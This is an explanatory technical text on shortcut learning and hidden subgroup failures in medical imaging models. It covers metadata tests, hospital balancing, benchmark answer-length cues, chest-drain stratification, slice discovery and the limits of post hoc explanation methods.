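A quicker check is to predict the label from metadata alone. The auditor uses cross-validation to train a simple model on attributes that should have no medical bearing on the label, such as the hospital, scanner, hour and file size. An AUC near 0.5 is reassuring. Badgeley and colleagues got an AUC of 0.89 from data on hospital routine, which is a serious warning, especially because their image model scored lower.

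This test needs no images and runs in minutes. A method that can combine inputs, such as one based on decision trees, would also find the clinic-and-camera pattern that is missed when each attribute's utility is measured separately. However, the test measures only whether the attributes predict the label, not whether a model could recover those attributes from the images.

### Predicting the source from the image

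When a dataset is pooled from several places, an auditor can train a model to identify the source of each image. Dack and Dai did this with four large public chest X-ray collections, three from the United States and one from Spain (*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, 2025). They drew 100,000 images from each collection, saved them all in the same format and size, and kept each patient's images in the same split. They then removed progressively more of each image.

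| What the model received | Correct source |
|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs, top corners covered | 99.3% |
| Lungs, heart and nearby vessels only | 99.0% |
| Map of the organs, without the X-ray itself | 86.6% |
| Outlines of the organs only | 88.6% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The outlines may reflect differences in the patients' build or how they stood, but the separate program that drew them may also have made different errors on each collection. Either way, standardising the files and covering the corners didn't hide where an image came from.

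Other tests check one image property at a time. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to a single one, such as sharpness, to test whether that property alone separates COVID-19 images from the rest. The networks detected shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

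Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm. *SHORTKIT-ML* compares 12 methods that search for shortcuts in the numerical summaries a pretrained network makes of each image. On artificial data with no shortcut, three methods falsely detected one. Requiring at least seven methods to detect a shortcut removed the false alarms, but only five detected a weak shortcut, so this rule would miss it.

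### Balancing the label across sources

If a model can nearly always recover the source of an image, making the source useless for predicting the label is more promising than trying to erase it. The failed attempts to clean the knee X-rays also suggest that erasing the source is a poor strategy.

Zech and colleagues tested this by drawing five training groups from their pooled X-rays. Each group had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

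| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Models that scored better on held-out images always scored worse in Indiana, so the problem in the stamped-mark example also occurs in real data. The differences in the last column are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, but the gap between the two scores was statistically significant for all four unbalanced groups and absent for the balanced one.

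The balanced groups used only a fraction of the available images, and a model trained on an artificial rate of pneumonia will estimate risks that need adjusting before use. Balancing by hospital leaves other shortcuts in place, such as the difference between wards and the emergency department, and it can't fix labels that mean different things at different hospitals. For example, part of Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate came from labelling software that counted a case whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

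### Shortcuts in test questions for language models

Developers often test medical AI models on multiple-choice questions that come with an image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. The score is supposed to measure how well a model interprets the image along with the patient's history. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of such questions, 7,706 in total, and removed parts of the questions to find out which parts the models needed.

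Given the image, the question and the answer options, the tested models answered 62.6% of the questions correctly on average. They still answered 54.0% correctly without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. Not all of the correct answers without the image come from shortcuts, because a patient's history can be enough for a diagnosis. But the options alone shouldn't reveal which answer is correct. In one of the question sets, a program designed to guess from the options and some background data, such as which set a question came from, was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

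People who write exam questions tend to make the correct option longer and more specific than the wrong ones. Length therefore predicts the answer, and any language model can recover it from the text, so it meets both conditions for a shortcut. When Wang and colleagues edited 306 questions to remove the difference in length, keeping the medical content and the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models also chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often, which suggests that length itself had influenced their choices. Removing implausible wrong options, such as those containing "always" or "never", lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

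These edits could have made some questions harder in other ways. Human reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits from this part of the study medically valid, so invalid edits are unlikely to account for the whole drop.

Wang and colleagues also assembled MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions that they filtered or repaired. Models answered 5.2% of these correctly without the image and 12.3% when given only the options. Random guessing among five options would give 20%. The scores are probably this far below chance because the selection favoured questions that depend on the image. A different model might still exploit clues that the tested ones did not, and Wang and colleagues call the set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts.

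## Subgroups hidden by an average score

A model that relies on a shortcut tends to fail on patients whose data lack it, and an average score can hide this. A hidden subgroup is a group of patients, not marked in the data, on whom a model does much worse than its average.

A subgroup can be small without being hidden. If a dataset has an age column and only 40 of its 10,000 patients are over 90, an auditor can count them, score the model on them and report that 40 is too few. An auditor can't do this for patients with pacemakers if no column records pacemakers, even if many of the patients have one.

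Suppose a model classifies 95% of most patients correctly, but only 60% of a group that makes up 5% of the total. Its overall accuracy is:

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 95% = 93.25%

Without the weak group, the model's accuracy would be 95%. That is 1.75 points higher, barely more than the margin of error of about 1.6 points in a test on 1,000 patients. Yet the weak group, which is 5% of the patients, accounts for about 30% of the model's mistakes.

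### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

The best-known medical example concerns pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air getting between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then recorded which images in the test set showed a drain.

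| Pneumothorax images | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

By his count, 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a chest drain, so the average score mostly reflected patients who had already been diagnosed and treated. The model was much worse at finding untreated pneumothorax, which can kill.

The model probably used the chest drain as a shortcut, but this may not explain the whole gap. Small untreated pneumothoraces are so faint that radiologists often miss them too, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate the gap.

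Researchers have proposed four reasons why a model might fail on a subgroup: the subgroup has few examples, its labels are poor, its signs of disease are subtle, or it lacks a feature that the model uses as a shortcut in other patients. They tested the first two on CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs sorted into 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. Removing three-quarters of the dolphins from the training data lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on marine mammals overall, but by 14 on dolphins. Mislabeling a quarter of the mountain photographs lowered accuracy by 5 points on outdoor scenes overall, but by 17 on mountains.

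The size of a group is a poor predictor of how well a model performs on it. On the MURA arm X-rays, the AUC was 0.98 for implanted metal and 0.76 for worn joints, although metal was the rarest abnormality compared and worn joints were the most common. Metal is easy to see, but worn joints are subtle, and Oakden-Rayner had found earlier that they were often labelled normal.

AUC can also hide poor performance on a subgroup. A hip-fracture model with an overall AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The AUC for subtle fractures did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so the failure appeared only in the share of fractures found at the model's working cut-off.

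Newer models show the chest-drain pattern too. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that had learned from X-rays together with written reports. Five did better when the pneumothorax images had drains, and the sixth was no better than guessing. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on top of MedCLIP, one of those five, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. Both studies used software to label drains in patients without pneumothorax. When Pedersen and colleagues checked five images by eye, three of those labelled "no drain" had one, so the true gap is uncertain.

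Evidence from a commercial product suggests that developers can avoid the problem. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a model whose training labels covered 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax, the less dangerous form, was 0.981, and about the same for patients without drains. Performance dropped most for patients who were not upright, the only group tested that had no label of its own in training. However, only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain, the test and training patients came from the same population, and several of the researchers worked for the vendor.

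### Drains, wires and the gap between men and women

Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models perform differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Anatomy seemed a natural explanation, but researchers who tested whether breast shadows caused the gap concluded that they did not. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, traced much of the gap for pneumothorax to chest drains. These are the shares of patients with a drain among 972 labelled cases from the CheXpert collection:

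| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

Ranking these patients only by whether they have a drain would give an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. A model that relies on drains will therefore seem to work less well on men, because drains are more common among men without a pneumothorax than among women without one.

Olesen and colleagues found a significant difference in AUC between the sexes on their ordinary test set. After they balanced the share of drains between men and women, the difference was no longer significant. This doesn't prove that the difference had vanished, and the patients' other illnesses might also contribute to it, but it suggests that the original gap was real and that sex was not its cause.

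The same study found a similar pattern for atelectasis, or collapsed lung tissue, this time involving the wires of heart monitors (ECG). The researchers labelled 100 images from each of the groups on which the model did best and worst:

| Share of images with ECG wires | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

This is what we would expect if the model treated wires as a sign of atelectasis. Olesen and colleagues think wires may also explain the gap between the sexes for this condition, though the evidence is weaker than for drains.

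The drain counts are uncertain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the NIH test set, but in the labels that Pedersen and colleagues used, the figure is about 63%. Pedersen and colleagues also found no notable gap between the sexes in MedCLIP, so the effect doesn't appear in every model.

### How many patients a search needs

Testing a suspected subgroup is fairly simple, but searching for subgroups that nobody suspects is much harder, because each one must contain enough patients to test.

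Suppose a model makes no mistakes on n patients from some group. If its true failure rate there is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A failure rate of 1% is still consistent with seeing no failures in 300 patients, and a rate of about 10% is consistent with seeing none in 30.

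Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as sex, diabetes and whether the X-ray machine was portable, make 2¹⁰ or 1,024 combinations. If 10,000 test patients were spread evenly, each combination would have about ten. Even if the model got all ten right, its failure rate in that group could be as high as 26%. (The approximation gives 30%, because it overstates the limit when n is small.)

Real patients aren't spread evenly, which makes many subgroups even smaller. If each of the ten attributes applied independently to a tenth of the patients, about 3,500 of the 10,000 would have none of them, and only about five would fall into each combination of exactly three.

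The precision of an AUC depends mostly on the number of patients with the disease. *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, a benchmark of chest X-rays, has between 8 and 22 positive test images for each of three rarer conditions, and the 95% intervals for their AUCs are roughly 0.24 to 0.41 wide.

Searching many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose the model is 95% accurate in all 1,024 groups of ten, and the auditor flags any group with at least three mistakes. The auditor will flag about 12 groups by chance alone. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor would have to require six mistakes out of ten. That stricter rule would usually miss a group in which the model is only 60% accurate, because such a group would reach six mistakes about one time in six.

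Comparing the best group with the worst has the same weakness. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that the gap will be above zero by chance even if the model works equally well for everyone. They repeatedly resampled patients, keeping each patient's images together, to estimate how large a gap chance would produce.

With that correction, none of their 117 chest X-ray models showed a significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either of two hospitals. But at one hospital, 107 of the models had significantly different false-positive rates between the groups, with a median gap of 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. The models ranked patients about equally well in each group, but one group's scores were higher overall, so a single cut-off affected the groups differently. As with the hip fractures,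 an auditor who compared only AUCs would have missed this.

### Searching automatically

Slice discovery is a family of methods that search for weak subgroups without using recorded attributes. ("Slice" here means a subset of the data.) These methods need a trained model, so someone auditing a dataset has to train a trial model first. They typically work in four steps:

1. Embed the cases. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, giving similar images similar numbers.
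2. Cluster them. A program groups cases that have similar numbers and that the model handled in a similar way.
3. Score the model in each group and put the worst groups first.
4. Describe each group by finding out what its members have in common.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) partly automated the last step. It used a network that embeds images and text in the same space, then searched for a phrase close to each group. To measure its success, the researchers built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each contained a known weak group that was rare, was badly labelled or lacked a shortcut that the tested model relied on. Even in these purpose-built settings, Domino found only 36% of the groups, though earlier methods found no more than 23%. It gave the exact name of the group in 35% of settings.

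Later work adapted Domino for medical images. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, left the true labels out of the clustering, so that hospitals could also use the method on new patients without a confirmed diagnosis. Their version assigns each case to the group where this product is highest:

P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(prediction | group)^γ

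The first term is the size of the group. The others measure how typical the case's appearance and the model's prediction are of that group. A higher γ gives the prediction more weight. In the paper's experiments, raising γ widened the differences in accuracy between groups, but eventually the members of each group had less in common.

When two artificial marks were added to X-rays, the method recovered the groups that the marks created. The marks were designed to have a strong effect, so real subgroups may be harder to find. On real photographs of skin, the method found 738 lesions on which the model was only 5% accurate. Of these, 721 were benign, so the model must have called at least 680 harmless lesions malignant.

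The larger follow-up, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), used 223,228 chest X-rays from a version of CheXpert with unusually detailed records. The trial model's task was to detect enlarged hearts. The researchers used one set of images to form 15 groups, scored the model on those groups in another set, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

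| | Recorded groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Share of enlarged hearts found | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| AUC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The ranges are wider partly because of the method. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model labeled almost every image as showing an enlarged heart, so it detected 98% of the true cases but correctly ruled out only 2% of the others. The method clusters images partly by the model's predictions, so it tends to group positive predictions together whether or not those patients share anything else. Bissoto and colleagues found no recorded attribute that explained this group, which was the only one whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images.

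Another group consisted largely of men with a high body mass index, and the model found only about 10% of their enlarged hearts. One more contained many patients with pacemakers. Several groups had no clear explanation, including two with similar records on which the model's accuracy differed by 6 points.

The results also depend on the network that embeds the images. With a general-purpose network, none of the 15 groups was linked to lung disease, but with one trained on biomedical data, four were. Olesen and colleagues used the internal values of the model under test. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering on such values may miss errors caused by differences in how staff took the images. Training pushes a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so its internal values may contain little trace of those differences.

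Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that discovering a group can identify which cases fail without revealing why. Someone with clinical knowledge still has to look at the images, propose an explanation and test it on other patients, as Olesen and colleagues did by balancing the drains.

### What the remedies cost

Relabelling the data by subtype lets developers measure how a model performs on a weak group and train it on that group. Relabelling can be expensive. Seah and colleagues, for example, had three specialist radiologists read every study in their test set, with access to earlier and later scans. Relabelling also covers only the subtypes someone thought to list, and a new treatment or device can make the list out of date.

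Once an auditor has named a subgroup, software can do some of the labelling quickly. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a chest-drain detector that an AI coding agent designed. It took 30 minutes to train on one graphics card and was 97.1% accurate on held-out images. But the drain labels it learned from cover only patients with pneumothorax, so that figure may not hold for patients without it, the group in which Pedersen and colleagues found the errors. Another detector, in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. The researchers kept only its most confident predictions and discarded roughly four-fifths of the images.

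Collecting more patients helps when the model does poorly on a group because it is rare, as in the dolphin example. It won't help much if the labels are wrong. It is also slow. If 1% of patients belong to the group, finding 300 of them through ordinary recruitment means recruiting about 30,000 patients. A specialist clinic could supply them faster, but the clinic might then predict the label and give the model a new shortcut. Repeating the few available cases during training is faster still, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that it can make the model worse for other patients.

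Developers can also retrain a model to do better on its weakest group. Bissoto and colleagues tried this with the group that contained many pacemakers, and balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, which is too few to be confident about a gain of that size.

The quickest remedy is to narrow the model's intended use. In the invented example, the developers could exclude the weak 5% of patients. The model's overall accuracy would rise from 93.25% to 95%, but only because it no longer classified those patients. The excluded patients would lose any benefit the model offers, and staff would have to read their cases unaided. Staff must also be able to recognise the group before they see a prediction. They can easily recognise patients with a high body mass index, but not those in a cluster that nobody can explain, although software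 could assign new patients to the cluster and flag them. Sometimes the excluded group is the reason for having the model. For example, a pneumothorax detector restricted to patients with chest drains would be accurate, but their doctors already know about the pneumothorax.

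## Why explaining a trained model afterwards often misses the problem

Automatic searches can find patients on whom a model does badly without showing what the model relies on. Developers often try to find that out with a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. In experiments, these explanations have been much better at confirming problems that developers already suspected than at alerting them to new ones. They still appeal to developers because an explanation that pointed to the stamped mark in the corner of the X-rays would reveal the shortcut even if nobody had recorded which machine took each image.

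### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction. For an image, the shares form a heat map. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how much the model's output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, often a black image, turns it into the real image in small steps, and adds up the gradients along the way. SHAP, which is popular for tables of data, estimates how much the prediction changes when a feature's values from other patients are replaced with the patient's own value, averaged over many combinations of the other features.

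In a concept test, the user chooses a concept, such as "hospital tag", and collects images that contain it. The best-known method, TCAV, trains a simple classifier to separate those images from others using the model's internal values. The classifier's weights define a direction among those values. For each concept and diagnosis, TCAV gives the user one number that measures how strongly a step in that direction affects the diagnosis's score.

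The third kind of explanation ranks training images by how much they affected the prediction for one test image. A common version, the influence function, estimates how the error on the test image would change if developers retrained the model with slightly more weight on one training image. The estimate doesn't require retraining.

Explanations could reveal some dataset problems. If a test image had a duplicate in the training set, a method that ranks training images by their relevance to a prediction would probably place the duplicate near the top. A heat map might have exposed the faulty emphysema labels, because a radiologist would see that it highlighted air under the skin instead of the lungs. But no explanation would have exposed the problem with the algorithm that chose patients for extra care, which used cost as a measure of illness. An explanation that past bills predict future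 bills would be correct, and would give no reason to doubt that bills measure illness.

### Planting a fault and looking for it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested all three kinds of explanation on models with faults they had planted, so they knew what a good explanation should show (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). One task was to place a child in one of five age groups from a hand X-ray, using 12,282 training images. The other two were grading arthritis in knee X-rays and recognising ten breeds of dog.

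The researchers altered the training images of a single class, which was pre-puberty for the hand images. In one version of the training data, each image in that class had a small tag with the letters "MGH", as if it came from a particular hospital. In another, each had a pair of vertical stripes, and in a third, a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on one of these signals, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many it then assigned to the altered class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the signals.

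They compared heat maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three main comparisons:

- **Known signal:** the faulty model's heat map for an image with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
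- **Unknown signal:** the faulty model's heat map for an ordinary image, against a normal model's. A high score is bad, because someone who inspects only ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** a normal model's heat map for an image with the signal, against the faulty model's. A high score is bad, because it would cast suspicion on a model that ignores the signal.

These are the results for the hand X-rays. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

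| Signal and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

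Someone who suspected that a model relied on the tag could confirm it by requesting a heat map for a tagged image. The same check failed for the blur. The heat maps also gave worrying false alarms. Normal models ignored the tag, yet their heat maps for tagged images had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map that marks only the tag. Guided Backprop, the best method at marking a known tag, was also the worst for false alarms.

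The scores for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps of ordinary images don't reveal the fault. But the similarity between the heat maps of faulty and normal models was 0.37, which is weak by their own scale, so the maps did differ. Working out how much of that difference came from the fault would require knowing how much the heat maps of two normal models differ. Even with that comparison, a hospital checking a single model has no normal version to compare it with.

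Concept tests detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers specifically tested for them, but detected the blur less reliably. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. An add-on called ACE proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

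The ranking of training examples worked when the test image had the signal, since the top-ranked training images then tended to have it too. But the ranking could also give false reassurance. One measure of a good ranking is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image, and this share rose when the model was faulty. This can happen because a model that groups images by their tags will also group them by class if only one class has tags.

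### What 200 users made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend dog-breed models for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants learned beforehand that a model might rely on a false signal. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: normal model | Warned: faulty model |
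|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who had no warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. This drop was statistically significant, so the explanations were of some use, but no method led these people to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only concept tests did. People shown training examples gave the normal and faulty models the same rating.

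Even a one-point difference needs caution, because people who were warned but given no explanation rated the faulty model a point higher than the normal one, which insight into the model wouldn't explain. The participants also weren't doctors judging a medical model, and about half had little or no familiarity with machine learning. A radiologist might be quicker to notice a heat map that highlights a hospital tag.

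Explanations have sometimes exposed hidden problems. In a famous case, one showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues argue that in such demonstrations the researchers often already knew or suspected the signal. SpRAy, an earlier method that Achara and colleagues describe, is a partial exception. It sorts a dataset's heat maps into clusters, which a person then checks for anything odd. The person doesn't have to specify the signal in advance, but still has to recognise it when they see it.

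A shortcut is hard to identify from a heat map when it has no particular location, as with the reversed colours of Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays. It is also hard to identify when it overlaps the disease. A chest drain lies in the same part of the chest as the collapsed lung it treats, so if a heat map highlights that area, the model could be relying on either.

### Information that people can't see

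Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown faults than these results suggest. They also criticised the similarity scores, using a toy example with artificial explanations. On the unknown-signal measure, ideal heat maps scored 0.991 and pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished between them.

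As an alternative, they replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on simple images of geometric shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to recognise whether an explanation came from a faulty model, then tested it on explanations from the other 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time.

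| Explanation | Flat shapes | Rendered 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The ranges cover three planted signals: a square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. On the 3D shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that would alert a person.

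This shows that a fault can leave traces throughout a model's explanations. But the paper's title calls the signals unknown, which is true only in a limited sense, because the classifier had already learned from explanations of 70 models with exactly the same fault. A hospital that could train 70 models to rely on a stamped mark would already know about the mark. A more useful experiment would be to train the classifier on many kinds of planted signal and test it on a kind absent from its training data, preferably in medical images.

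### Why SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing

Better heat maps may not solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on a whole class of attribution methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods have two properties. They are complete, which means that the shares add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for a set of reference cases:

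Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the reference cases

Here f is the model, x is the patient and Φⱼ is feature j's share. The methods are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's contribution.

Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide whether a model's output changes when a feature changes within some range around the patient's value. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering "yes", in the worst case among models that do respond to the feature. Specificity is the chance of correctly answering "no", in the worst case among models that don't. For any way of reading the attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that:

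specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

Three invented models show why. Each calculates risk by adding points for the brightness of the stamped mark to points for the rest of the image. Brightness runs from 0 (no mark) to 100. It is 50 in the patient's image, and 0 and 100 in the two reference images. The table gives the points each model adds for the mark, which change linearly between the brightness levels shown.

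| Brightness | 0 | 40 | 50 (patient) | 60 | 100 | Average of the two references | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Model C | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | −20 |

Model A ignores the mark, while model B adds 0 to 20 points as the brightness goes from 40 to 60. The mark's attribution is exactly 0 for both models. Suppose a user who sees this attribution concludes with probability h that the model responds to the mark. The user is then right about model B with probability h and about model A with probability 1 − h. Sensitivity therefore can't exceed h and specificity can't exceed 1 − h, so their sum can't exceed 1.

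In Model C, by contrast, the mark receives a large attribution even though small changes in brightness around the patient's value have no effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such models exist for every patient, every feature and every attribution value. Their proof requires a flexible enough type of model, such as ordinary neural networks, and some reference cases outside the range in question.

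The plain gradient does better here because it is right for all three models at the patient's value. It is 0 for models A and C and 1 point per unit of brightness for model B. But it describes only very small changes, so it doesn't show that erasing the mark completely would add 40 points of risk under model C.

Real training may rarely produce such worst-case models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the image sets was medical, and the image tests concerned single pixels, which is a harsher test than asking about a whole region, as a radiologist would.

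Cardozo and colleagues' classifier did better than chance using Integrated Gradients, which doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem covers every model a network could represent, while Cardozo's faulty models all came from the same training procedure and had the same planted signal. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that extra assumptions about the data or the training can make attributions informative. But an auditor who hasn't identified the fault doesn't know which of these assumptions hold.

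### Changing the input and watching the output

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach. To find out whether a model depends on a feature, change the feature and see whether the output changes. If it does, the model depends on it, so there are no false alarms. For a single feature, the chance of detecting a dependence with n random changes is:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ Lδ)ⁿ

In this formula, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range over which the auditor varies the feature, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 1%, δ = 5% and L = 1, each random change has a 40% chance of revealing the dependence, and five changes together have a 92% chance.

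The number of changes an auditor must test rises steeply when several features have to be varied together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a sensitivity above 90%. A 224-by-224 X-ray has 50,176 pixels, so nobody can search for an unknown shortcut by trying every combination.

An auditor who already suspects the stamped mark can erase it from a few hundred images and compare the predictions. This test takes little work and is convincing, but the auditor has to name the feature first and be able to change it without changing anything else. The traces of a hospital are much harder to erase than a mark. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify its source.

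### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Tables of clinical data pose another difficulty, because many of their columns are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features by importance can, at the same time, match what each model does, stay the same when developers retrain the model, and put every pair of features in order.

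The proof can be shown with creatinine and urea, which both build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so a model can use either. Suppose training produces one model that relies more on creatinine, and retraining with a different random seed produces an equally accurate one that relies more on urea. If a ranking of the two by importance stays the same after retraining, it must be wrong about one of the models.

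Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, and they consider this an underestimate because their test would have missed many cases. On a well-known breast cancer dataset, the order of correlated features flipped up to about half the time. The type of model also matters. In gradient boosting, where each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, whichever feature the first tree uses tends to stay ranked above the features correlated with it. In a random forest, the trees are built independently, so correlated features end up with similar importance.

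Explaining a trained model can miss a shortcut that is correlated with a real sign of illness. If patients with low blood oxygen are more often X-rayed with a portable machine, blood oxygen may rank as the most important variable in one trained model and the type of machine in another. An auditor who sees only the first ranking finds a sensible medical variable at the top and may stop looking.

Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models, which brought the rate of flips below 1%. Averaging gives interchangeable features roughly equal importance instead of ranking them arbitrarily. A tie in importance between blood oxygen and the type of machine would be a useful warning. However, the average describes what models trained on the data tend to do, and the one model a hospital has bought may behave differently.

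### Comparing heat maps across a whole dataset

Some newer methods no longer depend on a person inspecting one heat map at a time. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced OSCAR, which tests whether a model relies on a particular attribute, such as sex. It uses three models:

1. The model under audit.
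2. A reference model for the same diagnosis, trained on data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels.
3. A model trained to predict the attribute itself.

OSCAR divides each heat map into regions and ranks the regions by importance for each model. It then removes whatever the reference model's ranking can account for from the rankings of the audited model and the model that predicts sex, and correlates what remains. A high correlation means that the audited model uses the same parts of the image as the model that predicts sex, beyond what the diagnosis requires.

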